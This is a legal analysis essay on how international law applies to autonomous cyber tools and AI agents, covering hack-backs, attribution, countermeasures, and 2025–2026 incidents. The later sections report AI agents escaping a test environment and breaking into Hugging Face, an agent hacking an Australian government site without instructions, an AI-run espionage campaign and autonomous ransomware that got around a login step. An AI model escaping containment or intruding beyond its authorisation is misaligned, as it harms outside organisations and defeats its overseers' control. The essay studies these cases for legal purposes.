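A hack-back responds to an attack by entering the system it is coming from. Liivoja and Väljataga thought that automatic hack-backs raised harder legal questions than offensive tools. States usually build an offensive tool for one operation, so lawyers can study its likely effects in advance. A defensive tool has to identify the threat and its source, then choose a response, in circumstances nobody has specified.

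The law offers several possible justifications for responding, with different conditions.

| Justification | What must have happened | Must a state be behind it? | Main limits on the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countermeasure | A breach of international law | Yes | Normally notice first; harm in proportion to the injury; no force |
| Necessity | Grave and imminent peril to an essential interest | No | The only way to protect that interest; no serious harm to other states' essential interests; no force |
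| Self-defence | An armed attack | Disputed | No adequate peaceful means; no more force than it takes to end the attack |
| Retorsion | An unfriendly act, lawful or not | No | The response must itself be lawful |

The first obstacle to a countermeasure is attribution. Countermeasures are generally unavailable against criminals acting for themselves, so the tool, or the people relying on it, must be fairly certain that a particular state is responsible. This is difficult because attackers routinely work through other people's machines. If the attribution is wrong, the victim commits a wrongful act by taking the countermeasure.

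The second obstacle is the duty to give notice. Under the Commission's articles, the injured state must call on the other to stop, tell it that countermeasures are coming and offer to negotiate. This would rule out automatic responses if there were no exceptions, but the Commission allows for urgent cases. France, the Netherlands and the Pentagon's general counsel have rejected a duty to give notice where a warning would help the target to prepare. Britain objects that notice could reveal sensitive capabilities. Schmitt concludes that a state may skip notice if it has a good argument that it had to. His example is an attack on critical infrastructure that the victim can defeat only by exploiting an undisclosed flaw in the responsible state's systems.

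The response must also be proportionate to the injury, taking into account the gravity of the wrong and the rights at stake. It may not aim to punish. If the tool does excessive harm, the state has itself broken the law, usually by violating sovereignty. It often cannot argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

A plea of necessity avoids the first obstacle because the victim need not know who is attacking it. Its response may even affect an innocent state. Had A acted out of necessity in Schmitt's example, the damage in C might have been lawful, so long as it did not seriously impair C's essential interests. But international law defines neither "essential interest" nor "grave and imminent peril" well. A program must recognise that someone is attacking a power station, and also establish that the attack gravely threatens an interest the station serves and that there is no other way to protect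 that interest.

Self-defence is harder still. Haataja imagined a defensive program called Chaos, which protects state A's networks. When Chaos fails to block an attack from state B, it traces the source and disrupts it. Few states would object to the tracing alone. If Chaos went on to cause serious physical damage in B, A would have used force and would need to justify it as self-defence. Chaos would have to determine whether B was responsible, whether the incoming operation was an armed attack, whether anything short of force would stop it, and how much force was enough. Haataja thinks A could code some of this in advance, but not what counts as an armed attack, because that is partly a political judgment.

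In her paper for the CCDCOE, *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, Stroppa called self-defence, countermeasures and necessity "highly problematic" for autonomous tools. She thought the tools of the time could not determine whether an operation was unlawful or which state was behind it, and could not calibrate a response. She would still let states use them cautiously for retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful responses. Better AI might overcome some of her factual objections, but it would not settle where the threshold of an armed attack lies.

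Stroppa's conclusion is compatible with Schmitt's. Liivoja and Väljataga argue that legal duties belong to states and the people who act for them, so whether a machine can comply with the law is the wrong question. If the tool cannot make a legal assessment, people must make it beforehand, supervise the tool or restrict where it operates. Existing law may therefore govern automatic hack-backs largely by making many of them unlawful.

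Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, accepts in her chapter that existing international law governs these tools. She is concerned with who inside a state decides to use force. Many constitutions give the legislature a say, but most of them let the government respond to a sudden attack without the legislature's approval. Autonomous tools are built to respond to such attacks, and two of them could interact so fast and unpredictably that they draw their states into hostilities neither government chose. In 2018 the US Congress authorised the President and the Secretary of Defense to order cyber operations against continuing campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. The Pentagon must report such an operation to Congress within 48 hours, but an automatic exchange could be over long before then.

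This weakens the reassurance in Schmitt's first step. A human did decide to use the tool, but that decision may have consisted of a few defence officials approving general settings months earlier. That is enough for attribution, but it is a poor substitute for a decision about going to war. Deeks mainly proposes domestic remedies, such as better technical advice for legislators and statutory limits on the tools, so her criticism does not undermine the claim about international law.

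### What an attacker could have expected

In armed conflict, an unforeseen accident may not be a breach. Under the IHL rule on proportionality, an attacker must weigh the civilian harm it expects against the military advantage it anticipates. An attacker that made a reasonable assessment has not broken that rule merely because the civilian harm was greater than expected.

This is difficult to apply to a tool whose behaviour is hard to predict. Margulies (2020) explains why in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, another product of the CCDCOE project. Autonomous software can be brittle, so that a small change in its inputs changes its output arbitrarily. Poor data can bias it, and its reasoning can be impossible to explain. People also tend to trust it too much. If ignorance of these problems counted in an attacker's favour, states would have an incentive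 not to examine them closely.

The duty to take feasible precautions works against that incentive. Margulies proposes four kinds:

- mapping the adversary's network in advance
- having more than one system involved, including one that monitors the main tool
- helping to repair unintended damage, for example by supplying a patch
- regularly reviewing how the tool performs in the field

If A planned to release a self-spreading program against B's military supply computers, mapping might show that they share a network with a hospital. But mapping in peacetime can itself violate sovereignty by accident, as it does in Schmitt's example.

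Margulies would extend the duty of precautions to self-defence and countermeasures, though he acknowledges that the law is moving towards such a substantive duty but does not yet impose it. A state that took the precautions would get some leeway for effects that went beyond strict proportionality. This is more generous than Schmitt's position, under which the state bears the risk of what it could not foresee.

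Liivoja and Väljataga think that autonomy requires states to take many of their precautions earlier, when they design and test a tool and review its legality. They also identify a weakness in existing international criminal law, which does not deal adequately with negligence and recklessness. The operator of a tool that does unlawful harm is more likely to have been negligent or reckless than to have intended the harm, so a state could be responsible for unlawful deaths that no individual can be convicted of causing.

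### Fact and law

Schmitt concludes that autonomy presents few challenges for the rules on sovereignty and intervention. It sometimes makes them harder to apply with confidence, because the consequences are uncertain, but he calls these difficulties "dilemmas of fact, not law". He does not extend this conclusion to criminal law, so the weakness in that area does not refute it.

For attribution and effects he is largely right. The distinction is less convincing for automatic responses. A legal adviser can leave the meaning of "armed attack" open until a real case requires an answer. A state that automates its response has to choose a threshold in advance and will act on it every time. Schmitt himself says that a mistake about the law, such as where that threshold lies, is no excuse. Unsettled law is therefore more dangerous for a state that automates its decisions than for one that decides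 case by case.

Dustin Lewis, the Harvard researcher who had worried about the effect of Microsoft's proposal, asked in his chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's book what people must be able to do to apply the law satisfactorily. Officials of the state using the tool arguably need to understand how it will perform in the particular circumstances, judge its legality beforehand, set limits on it and work out afterwards who did what. Outsiders, such as another state or a court, need to be able to discover the operation, trace it to a state and assess it.

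Lewis puts all of this tentatively and does not say that autonomous tools fail these conditions. He cites Gregor Noll's argument that law cannot govern algorithmic warfare at all, but does not adopt it. Still, if Lewis is right, a dilemma of fact alone can stop the law from working even where it plainly applies. For example, A may owe C reparation for the computers that A's tool disabled, but C can claim it only if C finds out that A's tool was the cause.

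## AI agents that carry out intrusions: the argument since 2025

On 13 November 2025 the American AI company Anthropic reported that hackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' systems. Claude Code is an AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out long tasks with little human input. The operation gave lawyers a real case in which software had made most of the small decisions. Until then, they had tested the argument about autonomy mainly on Stuxnet and on invented cases.

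### The espionage campaign

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers targeted about thirty technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. The agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, including sorting the stolen data by intelligence value. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six points per campaign, for instance to approve a break-in or decide what data to keep. In one sequence Anthropic describes, the agent worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. The hackers had reason to check its findings, because it sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work.

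Attribution is easier than the degree of automation suggests, because people decided to use the agent and picked its targets. On Schmitt's reasoning, the agent's work counts as a state's if those people were acting for one. Anthropic had high confidence that they were a Chinese state-sponsored group, but it did not explain why, and "state-sponsored" is not a legal category. If the group was part of the Chinese government, its conduct is China's. If its members were contractors, attribution would require showing that they acted on China's instructions or under its direction or control. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice held that the acts of a rebel force were not all attributable to the United States just because it had financed, trained and equipped the rebels.

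If the campaign was China's, international law applies to it, but on the 2017 manual's reading the law may have forbidden very little of it. The agent copied data, and Anthropic reported no damage. Nobody made a demand, so there was no coercion and no prohibited intervention. Rule 32 of the manual states that peacetime cyber espionage does not in itself violate international law, though the way a state carries it out may. The agent also created hidden accounts so that the hackers could return, but the 2017 group reached no consensus on lesser effects of this kind.

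Terry (2024) disputes that reading in *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law*. He argues that the absence of harmful effects in the target state was never a convincing reason to treat remote spying as lawful, and he thinks the view became very difficult to sustain once the African Union rejected it. The union has 55 members, so its statement carries more weight than any single national position, although it is little evidence that those members refrain from spying themselves. If Terry is right, existing law already prohibited the break-ins and the manual misstates this rule.

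On either view, the answer would be the same if people had carried out the whole campaign without AI, so the campaign is not evidence that AI opened a gap in the law. But AI does make an old gap matter more. Spying on thirty organisations at once used to take a large skilled team, and the cost of that team limited how much of it states could do. If the law does not restrain espionage and the need for skilled people no longer limits it, there will probably be much more of it.

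### A difference of degree

Lawyers discussed AI-enabled cyber operations at two gatherings that autumn. The first was a panel at a September symposium held by American University in Washington with the CCDCOE, universities in Jerusalem and Singapore, and the Lieber Institute, West Point's centre for the law of war. The second was an online workshop of scholars, some with operational and technical expertise, organised by the US Army Cyber Institute and the Netherlands Defence Academy. Klaudia Klonowska's write-up, *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (Lieber Institute, 2026), dates the workshop to 12 and 13 November. Anthropic's news broke on the second day, so the participants can have had little time to study the case.

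The panel concluded that AI "may not change how the law applies" but makes states' existing obligations more complex, according to Emily Bobenrieth, a US Army lawyer who reported on it for the Lieber Institute. Machines bear no legal liability, so people have to plan for their errors earlier and more often. Commanders must also watch for signs that a system is behaving in ways nobody intended. Her account also points to a possible gap in legal review. US policy requires a review of new weapons, but the Pentagon's law of war manual says that not every cyber capability is a weapon, so a general-purpose coding agent might never be reviewed.

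At the workshop, some participants argued that AI would change the degree of a cyber operation's effects but not add new kinds, and that existing law was generally sufficient. Others replied that the technology was changing too fast for anyone to predict its implications, and that the number of operations might soon exceed states' capacity to defend themselves. They wanted lawyers to keep revisiting their conclusions. Klonowska herself concludes that there are "no qualitative differences" that would challenge existing legal regimes, which is rather firmer than the divided views she reports.

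Both events were discussions without votes, and neither write-up identifies the speakers or gives the number who held each view. Both dealt with armed conflict, so their conclusion that the law is broadly sufficient does not extend to a peacetime espionage campaign, where there are fewer rules.

The workshop's debates about civilians show what "more complex" means in practice. Civilians lose their protection from attack for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. Most participants thought that someone who builds an AI tool and no longer controls it has stopped taking part, much like a civilian who has planted a bomb and gone home. They disagreed about software engineers who work alongside troops. Some thought these engineers lose protection only while they are changing the system, while others thought they lose it for as long as they are on call to do so, which could be the whole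 length of a contract.

Speed raised a more awkward problem, because the law requires only the precautions that are feasible for a reasonable commander, and less is feasible when there is less time. It may then be reasonable to act on an AI system's output without checking it. But states choose how fast their own tools run, so if speed always excused a lack of checking, a state could lower its obligations by buying a faster system. Margulies's proposal that states take precautions before they release an autonomous tool would help, because speed during the operation does not excuse skipping precautions beforehand.

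The workshop's two Dutch organisers, Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers, had already looked for problems that only the combination of AI and cyber operations creates. In *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (Lieber Institute, 2025), they argued that most of the difficulties come from vague rules, from the nature of cyberspace or from AI in general. As an example of a problem specific to the combination, they described two allies that use the same self-directing malware against a common enemy. The malware disables military systems, but its effects spread to civilian ones with severe consequences. One ally considers this an attack under IHL and applies the rules on targeting, while the other does not consider it an attack and believes those rules don't bind it. Pouw and Pijpers feared that the purpose of IHL would be "hollowed out from below" if states used AI to get the greatest effect just below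 the threshold of attack.

States could close that gap by agreeing on the threshold, but they have not. Rain Liivoja, who co-edited the CCDCOE's 2021 book on autonomy, surveyed the dispute in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026). Several states now treat data as an object that an operation can attack, while Ukraine has recently taken much the same position as the majority of the Tallinn experts, who did not. Though sympathetic to the Tallinn approach, Liivoja concludes that rules mentioning no particular technology can still become uncertain when technology changes what people value, as it did with data.

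The next attempt to settle such questions is the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, led by Schmitt and Sean Watts, another law professor, with Klonowska as managing director. Drafting began in January 2025, and the project is due to run into 2027. Like the Tallinn Manuals, it is meant to explain how current law applies, in this case to AI-enabled military operations, and the editors will consult states. The autumn workshop supported the drafting of its section on cyber operations, and a meeting in April 2026 dealt with state responsibility. Schmitt was on a panel about AI at the September symposium, but Bobenrieth attributes no view to him. Because the manual is about warfare, it may offer less guidance on AI agents that break into systems in peacetime.

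### Agents that nobody sent

In 2026 several AI companies' own agents broke into outside systems without instructions to. The best-known case came to light in July. OpenAI was testing an agent's hacking abilities when the agent escaped the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts the largest public collection of AI models. The agent took about 17,600 actions, trying and abandoning routes until one worked.

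The international lawyer Tsvetelina van Benthem lists other incidents in *Two nodes of interaction* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. Anthropic acknowledged that an early version of Claude had hacked three companies during training, and in September it reported a fourth incident. Later that month the public learned that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government website without instructions or authorisation. OpenAI called the episode "misaligned model activity".

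If an American intelligence agency had sent that agent, Australia could at least have argued that the United States had interfered with a governmental function. But the rule on sovereignty binds states, and OpenAI is a private company. Its conduct would count as that of the United States only in certain cases, such as if the government had instructed or controlled the test, or later adopted the result as its own. Nothing in the published accounts suggests this. Australia therefore lacks a state to hold responsible, and it would face the same legal difficulty if an OpenAI employee had done the hacking by hand.

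Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, points out that domestic hacking law assumes a human who intended the break-in, and suggests that the US Congress may need to act. A prosecutor can charge a company or an engineer but may be unable to prove intent. The international rule on sovereignty would not require intent, but there is no state to hold responsible.

The table sets out how the answer depends on who runs the agent.

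| Who runs the agent | Is the intrusion a state's conduct? | If the agent goes beyond its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| A military or intelligence unit | Yes | Still the state's conduct |
| A contractor working for a state | Yes, if the state instructed, directed or controlled the operation | Doubtful |
| A company testing its own model | No, without state instructions or control | Makes no difference |
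| Criminals acting for themselves | No | Makes no difference |

Contractors may soon matter more, because a US government memo, which Just Security discussed in August 2026, sets up a programme for private companies to carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. If a company hacks on the government's instructions, the operation is likely to be attributable to the United States. But the International Law Commission's commentary says that a state that gives lawful instructions to private persons does not generally assume the risk that those persons will carry out the instructions unlawfully. The United States might use that argument if a contractor's AI agent went beyond its instructions and entered a foreign ministry's network, but a state could not use it to avoid responsibility for its own armed forces.

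Under the memo, attribution also affects which groups companies may target. They may not target a group that is part of a foreign government or operates wholly under its direction. If the intelligence agencies cannot show a connection to a government, they are to assume the group is a permissible target. AI agents that hide who is behind them would make that assumption wrong more often, and a company might then hack another state's agency by mistake.

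### What due diligence could add

A state can be responsible for failing to deal with a private hacker even when the hacking is not its own conduct. Under Rule 6 of the 2017 manual, a state must exercise due diligence so that nobody uses its territory for cyber operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. The CCDCOE's online toolkit separates this responsibility from a state's responsibility for its own conduct. *Leak of State-developed hacking tools* addresses whether one state breached its duty of due diligence, and separately whether another violated sovereignty or unlawfully intervened through a ransomware campaign.

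Applied to AI companies, the duty would require the United States to act against a harmful intrusion from its territory once it knew, or should have known, about it. Australia would not have to attribute OpenAI's agent to anyone, but it would have to show serious adverse consequences, and an intrusion into one website may not have had any.

After so many published incidents, no government with a large AI industry can plausibly say it is unaware that tests sometimes go wrong. That awareness may not be enough to oblige it to act, because the 2017 group rejected a general duty to take preventive measures. On the group's reading, a government that learned of an ongoing intrusion would have to take feasible steps to stop it, but would not have to inspect AI laboratories to prevent one. An agent can finish an intrusion in hours, which leaves a government little time to act.

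States also disagree about whether the duty is binding in cyberspace. The UN governmental experts listed a version of it as a voluntary norm in their 2015 report. A stricter duty that included oversight of dangerous tests would help countries in Australia's position much more, but it would go beyond what the Tallinn experts thought the law required.

### When a state's own defences stray

Van Benthem considers a hypothetical case in which a state is clearly involved. A government uses an AI model to defend its networks, and the model, without the knowledge of the people who deployed it, mounts an operation that interferes with another state's sovereignty. She asks whether the obligation to respect sovereignty requires intent or some other state of mind. She assumes that the obligation exists and looks for its elements in states' national positions.

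On the 2017 group's view, which Schmitt defended in 2020, the obligation does not require intent, so the operators' ignorance is no defence.

Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) argue that sovereignty, attribution and due diligence all "depend on identifiable human intent", so AI defences acting across borders challenge the basis of the current rules. This is hard to reconcile with the Tallinn position, under which attribution depends on a person's or body's relationship to the state, and due diligence depends on what the state knew and did. Their claim would fit prohibited intervention better, since that requires coercion, which implies a purpose. Their point about escalation is stronger. Escalation used to require a human decision, but it may now begin when one system automatically blocks or reroutes another's traffic.

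Causation raises a subtler difficulty. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) observes that international law increasingly relies on effects, causation and foreseeability. It is easy to show that the harm would not have happened if the state had not deployed the model, but legal causation also requires a link between conduct and harm that is direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. If courts applied that test to sovereignty, a state could argue that its model's actions were unforeseeable, and it would regain some of the excuse that Schmitt rules out.

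The answer would then depend on how precisely the state had to foresee the harm. Few operators could predict which foreign server a defensive agent would enter. After the incidents of 2026, though, any government should expect that a capable agent with internet access may enter systems it was not meant to. A test that required only this general foresight would be close to Schmitt's position.

### Thousands of small injuries

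Most of the legal tests in the Tallinn Manuals depend on how serious an operation is. Asaf Lubin and a co-author argue in Just Security's *Aggregating Illegality* that this lets an attacker spread harm across so many operations that none of them crosses a threshold. They start with ransomware, which locks victims out of their data until they pay. In July 2026 researchers reported what they called the first fully autonomous ransomware attack, in which an agent broke in, encrypted the data and wrote the ransom demand. When one login step failed, the agent found a way around it in 31 seconds. States already use criminal gangs for such work, and agents might let them do it without the gangs.

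Suppose state A uses AI agents to disable the booking systems of five hundred small haulage firms in state B, each for a day. No single intrusion is likely to violate B's sovereignty on the stricter readings of the rule, but together they might stop as much cargo as the two-day lockout of the port, or far more.

Lubin and his co-author think the law already has an answer in Article 15 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, which covers a breach made up of a series of acts "defined in aggregate as wrongful". The Commission's commentary gives examples such as genocide and apartheid, where the prohibition itself concerns a systematic pattern, but they reply that the list is only illustrative. Tribunals have found composite breaches of other rules, for instance where a state expropriates an investor little by little. The International Court of Justice has also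 considered whether several small attacks could together amount to an armed attack. They argue that if small acts can add up to an armed attack, they should also be able to add up to less serious breaches on what Milanovic calls the "hierarchy of gravity", the scale from violations of sovereignty up to aggression.

Canada has already accepted this for sovereignty, stating in its national position that a series of cyber activities can violate the rule even if none of them would do so alone. One state's position is not good evidence of general agreement. The wording of Article 15 also supports the argument less than Lubin and his co-author suggest, because "defined in aggregate as wrongful" can mean that the underlying rule must itself prohibit the pattern.

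Counting incidents as a series could let states add up unrelated ones to justify using force. The two writers answer that this is less dangerous for violations of sovereignty, which do not in themselves permit force. They admit that the acts must form a real series, and that nobody has settled what has to connect them. Belgium's position refers to links in time, source and cause. Agents make such links harder to find, since each may work in its own way and leave different traces.

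Their aggregation argument also doesn't make the 2025 espionage campaign unlawful. A series of operations has to breach the underlying rule, so if copying data remotely is lawful, thirty such thefts are lawful too. Aggregation helps when the law prohibits a kind of harm but each instance is too small to breach the rule.

### Legal review at machine speed

Large numbers also strain how states check their own operations. A Just Security article on AI agents notes that the supply of skilled operators often limits cyber operations today, and forecasts that agents will let these operations scale at a speed humans cannot match. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) illustrates the ratio of agents to people with Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026 and soon had more than 1.5 million agent accounts, with about 17,000 people behind them.

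A legal adviser who takes a day to assess one planned operation could not assess a thousand that begin in the same hour. Lawyers would have to review the system instead of each operation, checking what kinds of target the agents may enter, what they may do there, and when they must stop and ask. This is consistent with the September panel's call for earlier and more frequent legal thinking, and with the interest at CyCon, the CCDCOE's annual conference, in legal checks throughout a system's life.

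This is workable for rules that a lawyer can turn into fixed limits, such as a ban on entering hospital networks. It is much harder for proportionality in armed conflict, which someone has to judge attack by attack. International humanitarian law places the duty to take precautions on those who plan or decide upon an attack. If an officer approves general settings and an agent picks the targets, the officer may not have decided on any particular attack. One answer is to read the rule so that approving the settings counts as planning every attack that follows. That keeps the officer responsible, but the officer may know very little about any of the attacks.

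### Procedures, interpretation or new rules

The September panel thought the question for now was whether states were willing to adopt careful processes, not where the law was lacking. Better testing, contracts and reviews would meet many of the objections above when a government wants to comply, but they would do little about a government that prefers to stay just below a threshold. To address that, states need to agree on where the threshold lies.

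Liivoja does not expect a treaty to help. He reports that several panels at the 2026 CyCon regarded broad reform of IHL as unrealistic for now, so the law must develop through operational guidance, national legislation and states' published positions. Those positions follow states' interests, which AI may be changing. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes a trade-off in which a rule on sovereignty protects a state but also restricts its own operations abroad. Britain, which denies that the rule exists, designated its data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024. A country has more to gain from a rule that protects data centres as it comes to depend on them more.

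Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, want urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI itself. The case for new rules on AI is strongest for the companies' stray agents. Rules on how companies test and contain their models might have prevented the Australian breach. A clearer reading of sovereignty would not have helped, because no state had hacked Australia. New rules for companies would be compatible with the Tallinn experts' view that existing law governs states' cyber operations.
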